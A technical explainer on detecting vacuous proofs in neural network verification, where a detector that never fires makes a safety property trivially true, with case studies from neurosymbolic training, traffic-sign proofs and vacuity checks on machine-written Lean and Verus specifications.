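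The network trained with DL2 had an overall accuracy of 89.3%. Since about a tenth of the test images are sixes, it must have classified nearly all the other digits correctly, including the nines. So a detector can keep recognising the labelled examples of its concept while it stops firing on the inputs the rule is about.

Li and colleagues tested three other tasks. The share of satisfied constraints rose from 64.0% without the rule to 82.4% for handwritten formulas with very few labels, and from 43.9% to 69.0% for shortest paths in a graph. For photographs in 100 classes, it reached 81.1% to 88.2%, depending on the network, while no competing method exceeded 78.4%. These tasks provide little evidence about detectors, because their rules (for example, that two arithmetic operators can't be adjacent) have no antecedent that one network could make false.

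MatLP penalises a violation by max(0, p − q). Whenever p is above q, the penalty pushes p down and q up at the same rate. At p = q = 0.1 the penalty is zero, so it changes neither. Takemura and Inoue credit MatLP's success to a one-to-one link between network outputs and logical statements. But NeurASP, which has such a link, scored 0.0%, and DeepStochLog succeeded without one, so Takemura and Inoue conclude that the optimisation method also matters.

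They also swapped the digits, hiding the nines and giving the rule "if the rotated image is a six, the image is a nine". DeepStochLog recognised 96.2% of the nines, but it read only 1% of the rotated nines as sixes, compared with 82% for the network trained without the rule. The network succeeded by the usual measure, because it learned the missing digit, but it satisfies the rule almost vacuously, because the antecedent hardly ever holds on the images the rule was written for. Good behaviour from the controller after training is therefore no evidence that the detector still fires.

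### Rules that hold for the wrong concept

Takemura and Inoue distinguish these *constraint satisfaction shortcuts* from *cognition shortcuts*, which other work calls reasoning shortcuts. In a cognition shortcut, the network uses its concepts but has attached them to the wrong things. Suppose a network is trained on pairs of digit images labeled only with their sums, 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. It can classify 2s as 3s, 3s as 2s and 4s as 3s and still get all four sums right.

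The equivalent for stop signs is a jointly trained detector and controller where the detector fires on lorries and the controller brakes for them. As before, only labelled images reveal the mistake.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, ask when a set of rules allows only the intended concept assignment. They treat each assignment as a solution to a constraint problem and count the solutions. A small driving version has three scenes: a sign, a lorry and an empty road. In each scene the detector fires or doesn't, and the car brakes or doesn't. The braking rule excludes firing without braking, which leaves three of the four combinations per scene and 3³ = 27 solutions overall. In eight of them the detector never fires. Adding the label "the detector fires on the sign" leaves nine solutions, and the car brakes at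 the sign in all of them.

In general, such questions are hard:

- Deciding whether the intended solution is the only one is coNP-complete. One alternative is easy to check once somebody finds it, but every known method for proving that none exists can take exponential time.
- Counting the alternatives is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.
- Choosing the smallest set of extra labels from a given list that removes every alternative is NP-hard.

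A solver still handled eight benchmark problems, with up to 21 network outputs, in about half a second or less each. It stopped counting alternatives at 10,000, a limit four problems reached. For one of these, a driving data set, a greedy repair had to fix the meaning of all 21 outputs. For all four, Takemura and colleagues used a few synthetic examples instead of the full rules, so the real problems may have fewer alternatives.

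Most of their theory assumes that outputs and concepts correspond one to one. This assumption rules out a silent detector by definition, since a detector that gives the same answer for "sign" and "no sign" never uses one of its two concepts. Analysis of a guarded property should therefore use the version without the assumption, which their program also supports.

Training can fail to find the correct solution even when it is the only one. Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 to the four sums of digits leaves only the correct reading. In Takemura and Inoue's experiments, NeurASP's accuracy then rose from 41.1% to 97.4%, while MatLP reached 68.3% and Logic Tensor Networks, a method based on fuzzy truth values, stayed at 19.1%.

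### Four remedies and their evidence

**Freezing the detector** is the safest choice, because training can't lower the output of a network it can't change. None of these studies compares frozen with trainable detectors, but the argument hardly needs an experiment. The engineer has to freeze every layer the detector depends on. Some layers also keep running averages of the data they process and update them during training even when the weights are fixed. The engineer can check for this by running the detector on the same photographs before and after training, when its outputs should be identical.

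**Stopping the gradient through the antecedent** means treating p as a constant when computing the slopes. At p = q = 0.1, the slope in p becomes zero and the slope in q stays at −0.1. In the closest test of this, van Krieken and colleagues compared two losses that differ only in whether the antecedent receives a gradient. Accuracy was 97.0% with that gradient, 90.6% without it, and 95.0% when training without rules. Their rules were also meant to teach the classifier the antecedents, so this doesn't show that stopping the gradient would harm a detector that already works. Their loss also raised the consequent at full strength even when p was only slightly above q, whereas p(1 − q) scales that push by p. If the detector and controller share layers, improving the controller can still change the detector.

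**A loss term on labelled positives** penalises the detector for not firing on known signs. *Learning from Rules Generalizing Labeled Exemplars* (Awasthi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) uses one with text rules such as "a review containing 'highly recommend' is positive". A second network estimates where each rule applies, so it can switch this rule off for "I would highly recommend this phone if it weren't for their poor service". To keep the network from switching rules off everywhere, the loss term penalises it for switching a rule off on the example that inspired the rule.

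Removing that requirement lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 83.8% on question classification and made even less difference on three other tasks. This is weak evidence against the remedy, because another term still rewarded firing on labelled examples that agreed with the rule, and Awasthi and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy, not how often the rules fired. The DL2 result suggests that the labelled signs should come from the region where the property has to hold.

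The closest counterpart to **a minimum firing rate** is in control theory. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) train a controller together with a function V that acts like an energy. The rule requires that if V(x) is below a limit ρ, the next state has a lower V and stays inside a given box. Wherever V(x) is at least ρ, the rule passes verification regardless of what the controller does.

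In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that training could satisfy this rule by making V large almost everywhere, which leaves a "vacuously small" set of states with a guarantee. They add a loss term that rewards a large set, then verify the trained networks with α,β-CROWN. For a simulated drone with incomplete sensor information, the verified set was 164 times as large as the one Yang and colleagues obtained, and verification took 0.8 hours instead of 8.9. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the added loss term, because the earlier method also tried to enlarge the set, and Shi and colleagues changed the training procedure as well.

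The comparison with a stop-sign detector is imperfect because every extra state in the verified set is useful, whereas a detector can meet a minimum firing rate by firing on lorries. The minimum should therefore apply to the firing rate on labelled signs, which makes this remedy a version of the previous one.

If the networks must be trained jointly, the engineer can track the detector's recall throughout training, using labelled signs from the region that are held out from both networks. If recall falls while the rule's loss improves, the engineer has reason to stop, even if the firing query would still find an input.

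## Diagnosing a suspicious proof and reporting a sound one

If the firing query returns UNSAT after a successful proof, the engineer has to find out why the detector never fires. Someone reviewing another person's proof often has less information, because the published verdict may not come with a firing query. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* contains such a case and describes the networks in enough detail for an audit.

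### Fifty proofs about traffic signs

Xie and colleagues tested the property "if the detector recognises class c, the classifier outputs c" on handwritten digits and on German traffic signs. The classifier takes the place of the controller. For each class they trained a classifier and a separate detector with two outputs, "yes" and "no". They used ten classes from each data set and ran each one five times with different networks, for a total of 50 runs per data set.

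| | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 784 pixels (28 by 28) | 256 pixels (16 by 16) |
| Classifier | 3 hidden layers of 10 neurons, 10 outputs | 3 hidden layers of 12 neurons, 43 outputs |
| Detector | 3 hidden layers of 10 neurons | 3 hidden layers of 5 neurons |
| Result | counterexamples, one timeout | proved in every run |

Xie and colleagues attribute the traffic-sign result to the low resolution of the images. They believe the detectors did not recognise their class, which made the property vacuously true, but they report no query on a detector alone.

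Even without that remark, the result would be reason enough to run a firing query. The property has no precondition, so it covers every input, including noise. Training tends to make two networks agree on pictures of signs, but it does nothing to make them agree on noise. If the detectors fire at all, the proofs mean that each classifier agrees with its detector on every input that makes the detector fire, however meaningless the input is.

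Two simple networks show how much this demands. Suppose the detector outputs "yes" when x1 + x2 ≥ 1.3, and the classifier outputs "sign" when x1 + 1.1·x2 ≥ 1. On the unit square, the classifier agrees wherever the detector fires. Without limits on the inputs, (100, −98) is a counterexample, because the detector's sum is 2 and the classifier's is −7.8. Over the whole plane, the classifier can agree only if the two boundary lines are parallel, which separately trained networks will almost never produce. ReLU networks are made of linear pieces, some of which extend to infinity, so they are likely to have the same problem. Agreement is easier if the experiment kept pixels within their normal range, but it still has to cover all the noise in that range.

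Another experiment in the same paper also makes perfect agreement hard to believe. Xie and colleagues tested whether pairs of networks with different architectures always produce outputs within a small distance of each other. The verifier found a counterexample in every run, on both data sets. This is only indirect evidence, because comparing output values is a stricter test than comparing classes.

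Low resolution may not fully explain why some detectors don't fire. In the experiment that used an autoencoder in the antecedent, the traffic-sign images also had 256 pixels, and the classifiers had only ten hidden neurons. Yet every run produced a counterexample, which had to be an input that the classifier assigned to the class in question. So a small network can output a class at this resolution, though not necessarily on real signs.

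Two further problems may have handicapped the detectors, though both are guesses. A detector for one of 43 equally common signs is right 98% of the time if it always answers "no", compared with 90% for one of ten equally common digits. In a network with only five neurons per layer, training can also leave all five neurons of one layer at zero for every input, which makes the output constant. Resolution could well have contributed too, because the first ten classes in this data set are mostly speed limits, which differ in one or two small numerals. Those ten classes do not include the stop sign, which is the paper's motivating example.

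### Queries that separate the explanations

Four explanations fit the verdicts. One is a silent detector, and two are mistakes in translating the property for the solver. Nothing suggests that Xie and colleagues made either mistake, but the verdicts alone can't rule them out.

- **The detector never outputs "yes".** The firing set is empty.
- **The encoding of "yes" is wrong.** The detector computes one score for "yes" and one for "no", and the constraint should be that the "yes" score is at least as high. The paper writes the condition as y2 = 1. Someone who copies that literally may require the "yes" score to equal the number 1, which excludes most or all of the images that the detector accepts.
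- **The encoding of the forbidden output is wrong.** The classifier violates the property if at least one of the other 42 scores is higher than the score for c. If the query requires all 42 to be higher, the solver looks only for images on which c comes last and misses most violations.
- **The networks really agree.** The detector fires on some images, and the classifier outputs c on all of them.

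Swapping "yes" and "no" is a less likely explanation. The property would then require the classifier to output c on every image the detector rejects, and the solver would probably find a counterexample quickly.

The firing query can return UNSAT either because the detector never fires or because "yes" is encoded incorrectly. To distinguish the two, an engineer can run the networks on a photograph in the ordinary way, then fix every input in the solver to the photograph's pixel values and check that the constraints give the same answer. This should take seconds, because fixing all the inputs leaves the solver almost nothing to search.

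| Explanation | Firing query | "Yes" constraint on a photograph the detector accepts | Forbidden-output constraint on a photograph the classifier puts in another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| silent detector | UNSAT | no such photograph | SAT |
| wrong encoding of "yes" | often UNSAT | UNSAT | SAT |
| wrong encoding of the forbidden output | SAT | SAT | UNSAT on most photographs |
| real agreement | SAT | SAT | SAT |

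The firing query would take very little computation here. Each traffic-sign detector has 15 hidden neurons, so the solver has at most 2^15 = 32,768 combinations of active and inactive neurons to check, each of which leaves a linear problem. Xie and colleagues ran the main proof, which involves 51 hidden neurons, on a laptop.

Xie and colleagues also published their code, data and specification networks, so anyone could still run the query. There seems to be no published answer, either from them or in later work. Until there is one, the 50 proofs are best treated as probably vacuous and shouldn't count as evidence about the classifiers.

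### From symptom to repair

An engineer who has the networks can go further than a reviewer and find out why a firing set is empty. The most useful test is to run the detector on a few photographs of real signs and check where the photographs lie relative to the region X.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The region query returns UNSAT. | contradictory precondition | Find the limits that exclude each other and correct them. |
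| The detector fires on a photograph, but the solver's constraints exclude the same photograph with its pixels fixed. | wrong encoding | Correct the translation and repeat the test on several photographs. |
| The detector fires on photographs, but their pixel values are on a different scale from X. | wrong input scaling | State X in the units that the network receives. |
| The detector fires on photographs in the right units, but none of them lies in X. | region without positives | Widen X, or drop the rule for this region if it isn't needed there. |
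| Signs in X get higher outputs than other images, but stay below τ. | threshold too high | Set τ from labelled signs. |
| Signs in X get no higher outputs than other images. | defective detector | Retrain or replace the detector. |

The order of the rows matters, because a mistake near the top can produce the symptoms of one further down. Wrong scaling is a good example. Suppose the running example's detector arrives as a file that expects values from 0 to 255 and divides by 255 internally:

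> g = ReLU((x1 + x2)/255 − 1) − ReLU((x1 − x2)/255).

The engineer assumes that the inputs run from 0 to 1 and writes the region accordingly. The first term is then always zero, because (x1 + x2)/255 is at most 2/255. The detector's output never exceeds 0 in the region, so the detector looks defective even though it works. Given a photograph with the values (230, 230), which lies far outside the region, it outputs 460/255 − 1, or about 0.80, well above the threshold of 0.3. With the region corrected to run from 0 to 255, the detector fires on objects of size about 166 or larger.

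Several causes can also occur together. If the threshold in this example were 1.1 instead of 0.3, correcting the scale would still leave the firing set empty, since g never exceeds 1. The engineer should therefore repeat the firing query after each repair and return to the top of the table if the answer is still UNSAT.

Once the detector fires, the engineer has to prove the main property again, because the old proof covered an empty set and doesn't apply to the inputs on which the detector now fires. Suppose the careless controller, f = 0.8 − x2, has passed on the unit square with τ = 1.1, and the labelled signs suggest a threshold of 0.5. At (0.77, 0.77) the detector outputs 0.54, which is above the new threshold, but f is 0.03, so the car doesn't brake and the property fails. The repaired controller, f = 0.6 − x2, passes at the same threshold.

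The controller was already driving past those objects, and the verification has only now detected it, even if the repair seems to have broken something that worked. The next repair should be to the controller, not the threshold.

A firing input still counts after the engineer lowers the threshold or widens the region, but retraining the detector calls for a new check.

### Vacuity checks for machine-written statements

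The same problem occurs in other branches of formal verification because language models now write many of the statements to be proved. A statement written by a model can look right and have a correct proof even though nothing can satisfy its assumptions.

Much of this work uses Lean, a proof assistant. People or models write theorems and proofs in its formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A theorem's hypotheses correspond to the antecedent. If they contradict each other, the kernel accepts a proof of any conclusion, just as a verifier accepts any controller when the firing set is empty.

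*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a project to translate a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. As one check, a language model translates each Lean statement back into English, and a second model compares the result with the source. A statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals passed this check, but reviewers who later examined its proof found that two of its hypotheses, about the completeness and the ordering of the zeros, contradicted each other.

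Mei and Douglas therefore added a mechanical check. It replaces the theorem's conclusion with VacQ, an opaque statement about which Lean has no information, and recompiles the existing proof. If the proof still compiles, it would work for any conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses are contradictory. The check is close to replacing the consequent with false, as in the replacement theorem.

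The Lean check reuses one existing proof, while the firing query searches all inputs in the region. A vacuous theorem can pass the Lean check if its proof happens to use the conclusion. Unsatisfiable cores have a similar limitation, because a proof can use the controller without needing it.

Mei and Douglas combine the vacuity check with language-model review and numerical tests. On 471 statements from their own project, 4.8% of the statements that this combination accepted were wrong, compared with 15.7% for a single language model as judge. But it also flagged 45% of the correct statements. They don't report how much the vacuity check contributed.

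Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for defects in five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test theorem-proving models. Their vacuity checker tries to derive a contradiction from a theorem's hypotheses and doesn't need a proof of the theorem, which makes it more like the firing query. Deriving a contradiction proves that the theorem is vacuous, but if the checker fails, the hypotheses may still be contradictory in a way that its automatic methods can't find. A complete network verifier, by contrast, can settle the question either way, given enough time.

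The full set of checkers produced 4,833 findings across 13 versions of the collections, which contain about 10,000 problems. Machine-checked certificates confirm the defect in 398 of these findings. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list 199 findings of unproved axioms and 79 counterexamples, but they don't count vacuous theorems separately. The totals aren't defect rates, because many of the versions overlap.

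The mistake can be small. In one of their examples, a competition problem concerned an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. The Lean version expressed "shortest" by requiring that no number below N is a period. But zero is below N, and it always counts as a period because moving a word by zero places never changes it. The hypotheses were therefore impossible to satisfy, and a model could prove the theorem without doing any combinatorics. Restricting the requirement to numbers above zero fixes the error.

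*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked specifications written for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Each function has a contract, which is a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its results. The researchers had language models write contracts and proofs for 762 tasks, then examined 7,081 results that Verus had accepted.

Wang and colleagues checked for vacuity by using Verus to try to prove that the precondition is always false or that the postcondition is always true. This check flagged 104 of the 7,081 results (1.5%), mostly for postconditions that were always true. They also ran test cases and compared each contract with a reference contract. Only 42.3% of the accepted results passed all three kinds of check, so vacuity explains a small part of what was wrong. Among 61 reference contracts that looked suspicious, reviewers identified 36 candidate defects,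 including six vacuous contracts.

The 1.5% figure is much lower than the 21% that Purandare and Somenzi found for hardware formulas, but the two checks test for different things. The Verus check considers the precondition and the postcondition only as wholes, so it would miss the problem in the traffic-sign proofs, where the precondition is "true" and the detector appears inside the postcondition. The formula "If the detector outputs yes, the classifier outputs c" is false for some combinations of outputs. It may hold for these networks only because the detector never outputs yes, and detecting that requires a firing query.

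### Writing the check for today's network verifiers

Published descriptions of VNN-LIB, Vehicle and Marabou don't appear to mention a built-in vacuity check for detector-guarded properties. Users will probably have to write the extra queries by hand, as Kresse and colleagues did for confidence thresholds.

In VNN-LIB, the firing query is an ordinary file that refers to the detector instead of the controller. For the running example with sizes up to 0.4, it looks like this in the older version of the language, where X_0 and X_1 are the inputs and Y_0 is the detector's output:

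```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
(assert (<= X_1 0.4))
(assert (>= Y_0 0.3))
```

A complete verifier returns UNSAT, and changing 0.4 to 1.0 makes it return SAT. With version 2.0, the engineer can instead copy the main query and delete the constraint on the controller's output.

Vehicle users can write the firing query as a second property stating that some input in the region makes the detector fire. Marabou users need only a short Python script. *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026) introduces the package maraboupy for this kind of use.

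A script that runs all the queries should not reduce them to "pass" or "fail". If the main property is proved, the firing query can still have three outcomes, and each deserves its own label:

- **Proved, detector fires.** The firing query returned an input, and the deployed detector fires on it.
- **Proved, vacuous.** The firing query returned UNSAT.
- **Proved, vacuity unknown.** The firing query ran out of time, or the deployed detector did not fire on the input.

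Verifier developers could add this as an option without new algorithms. Recognising the antecedent automatically is harder, because a VNN-LIB file doesn't mark which constraints came from the "if" part of the property. The user would have to label those constraints or give the tool the original property before it is translated into a query.

### What to put in the report

The following table lists what a verification report should contain. The middle column describes the repaired controller on the unit square, with invented figures for the photographs, and the last column gives what Xie and colleagues published about the traffic-sign proofs.

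| Item | Running example | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Region | redness and size from 0 to 1 | no restriction |
| Threshold | 0.3, fixed before the first proof | detector outputs "yes" |
| Firing input | (0.9, 0.9), where g = 0.8 on the deployed detector | none |
| Realism of that input | photograph of a stop sign | no information |
| Size of the firing set | 18.4% of the region's area | no information |
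| Miss rate | 4 of 40 photographed signs | no information |
| Firing query (consequent replaced by false) | SAT | no result |
| Compliance query (antecedent replaced by true) | SAT, no braking at (0, 0) | no result |
| Main property | proved | proved in all 50 runs |

The report should give the region's units and any preprocessing, so that a reader can check whether a given photograph lies inside the region. It should also provide the firing input as a file that others can run, along with the versions of both networks. If the input is a synthetic image, the report should include a picture of it and identify who judged whether it shows a sign.

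For camera images, the report should give the size of the firing set as the share of recorded frames on which the detector fires. It should also give the miss rate, counting signs outside the region as misses, and state the uncertainty in that rate. Four misses among 40 independently chosen signs are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 24%.

The report should also list the regions and thresholds the engineer tried before the proof succeeded. If the first four thresholds produced counterexamples and the fifth produced a proof, that proof may be sound, but the reader needs the counterexamples to see which inputs the final property no longer covers.

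If the firing query doesn't finish, the entry should read "unknown" and give the highest detector output found and the lowest proven upper bound. For example, from "highest output found 0.27, upper bound 0.41, threshold 0.3", the next engineer can see that the question is still open and how far the search got.
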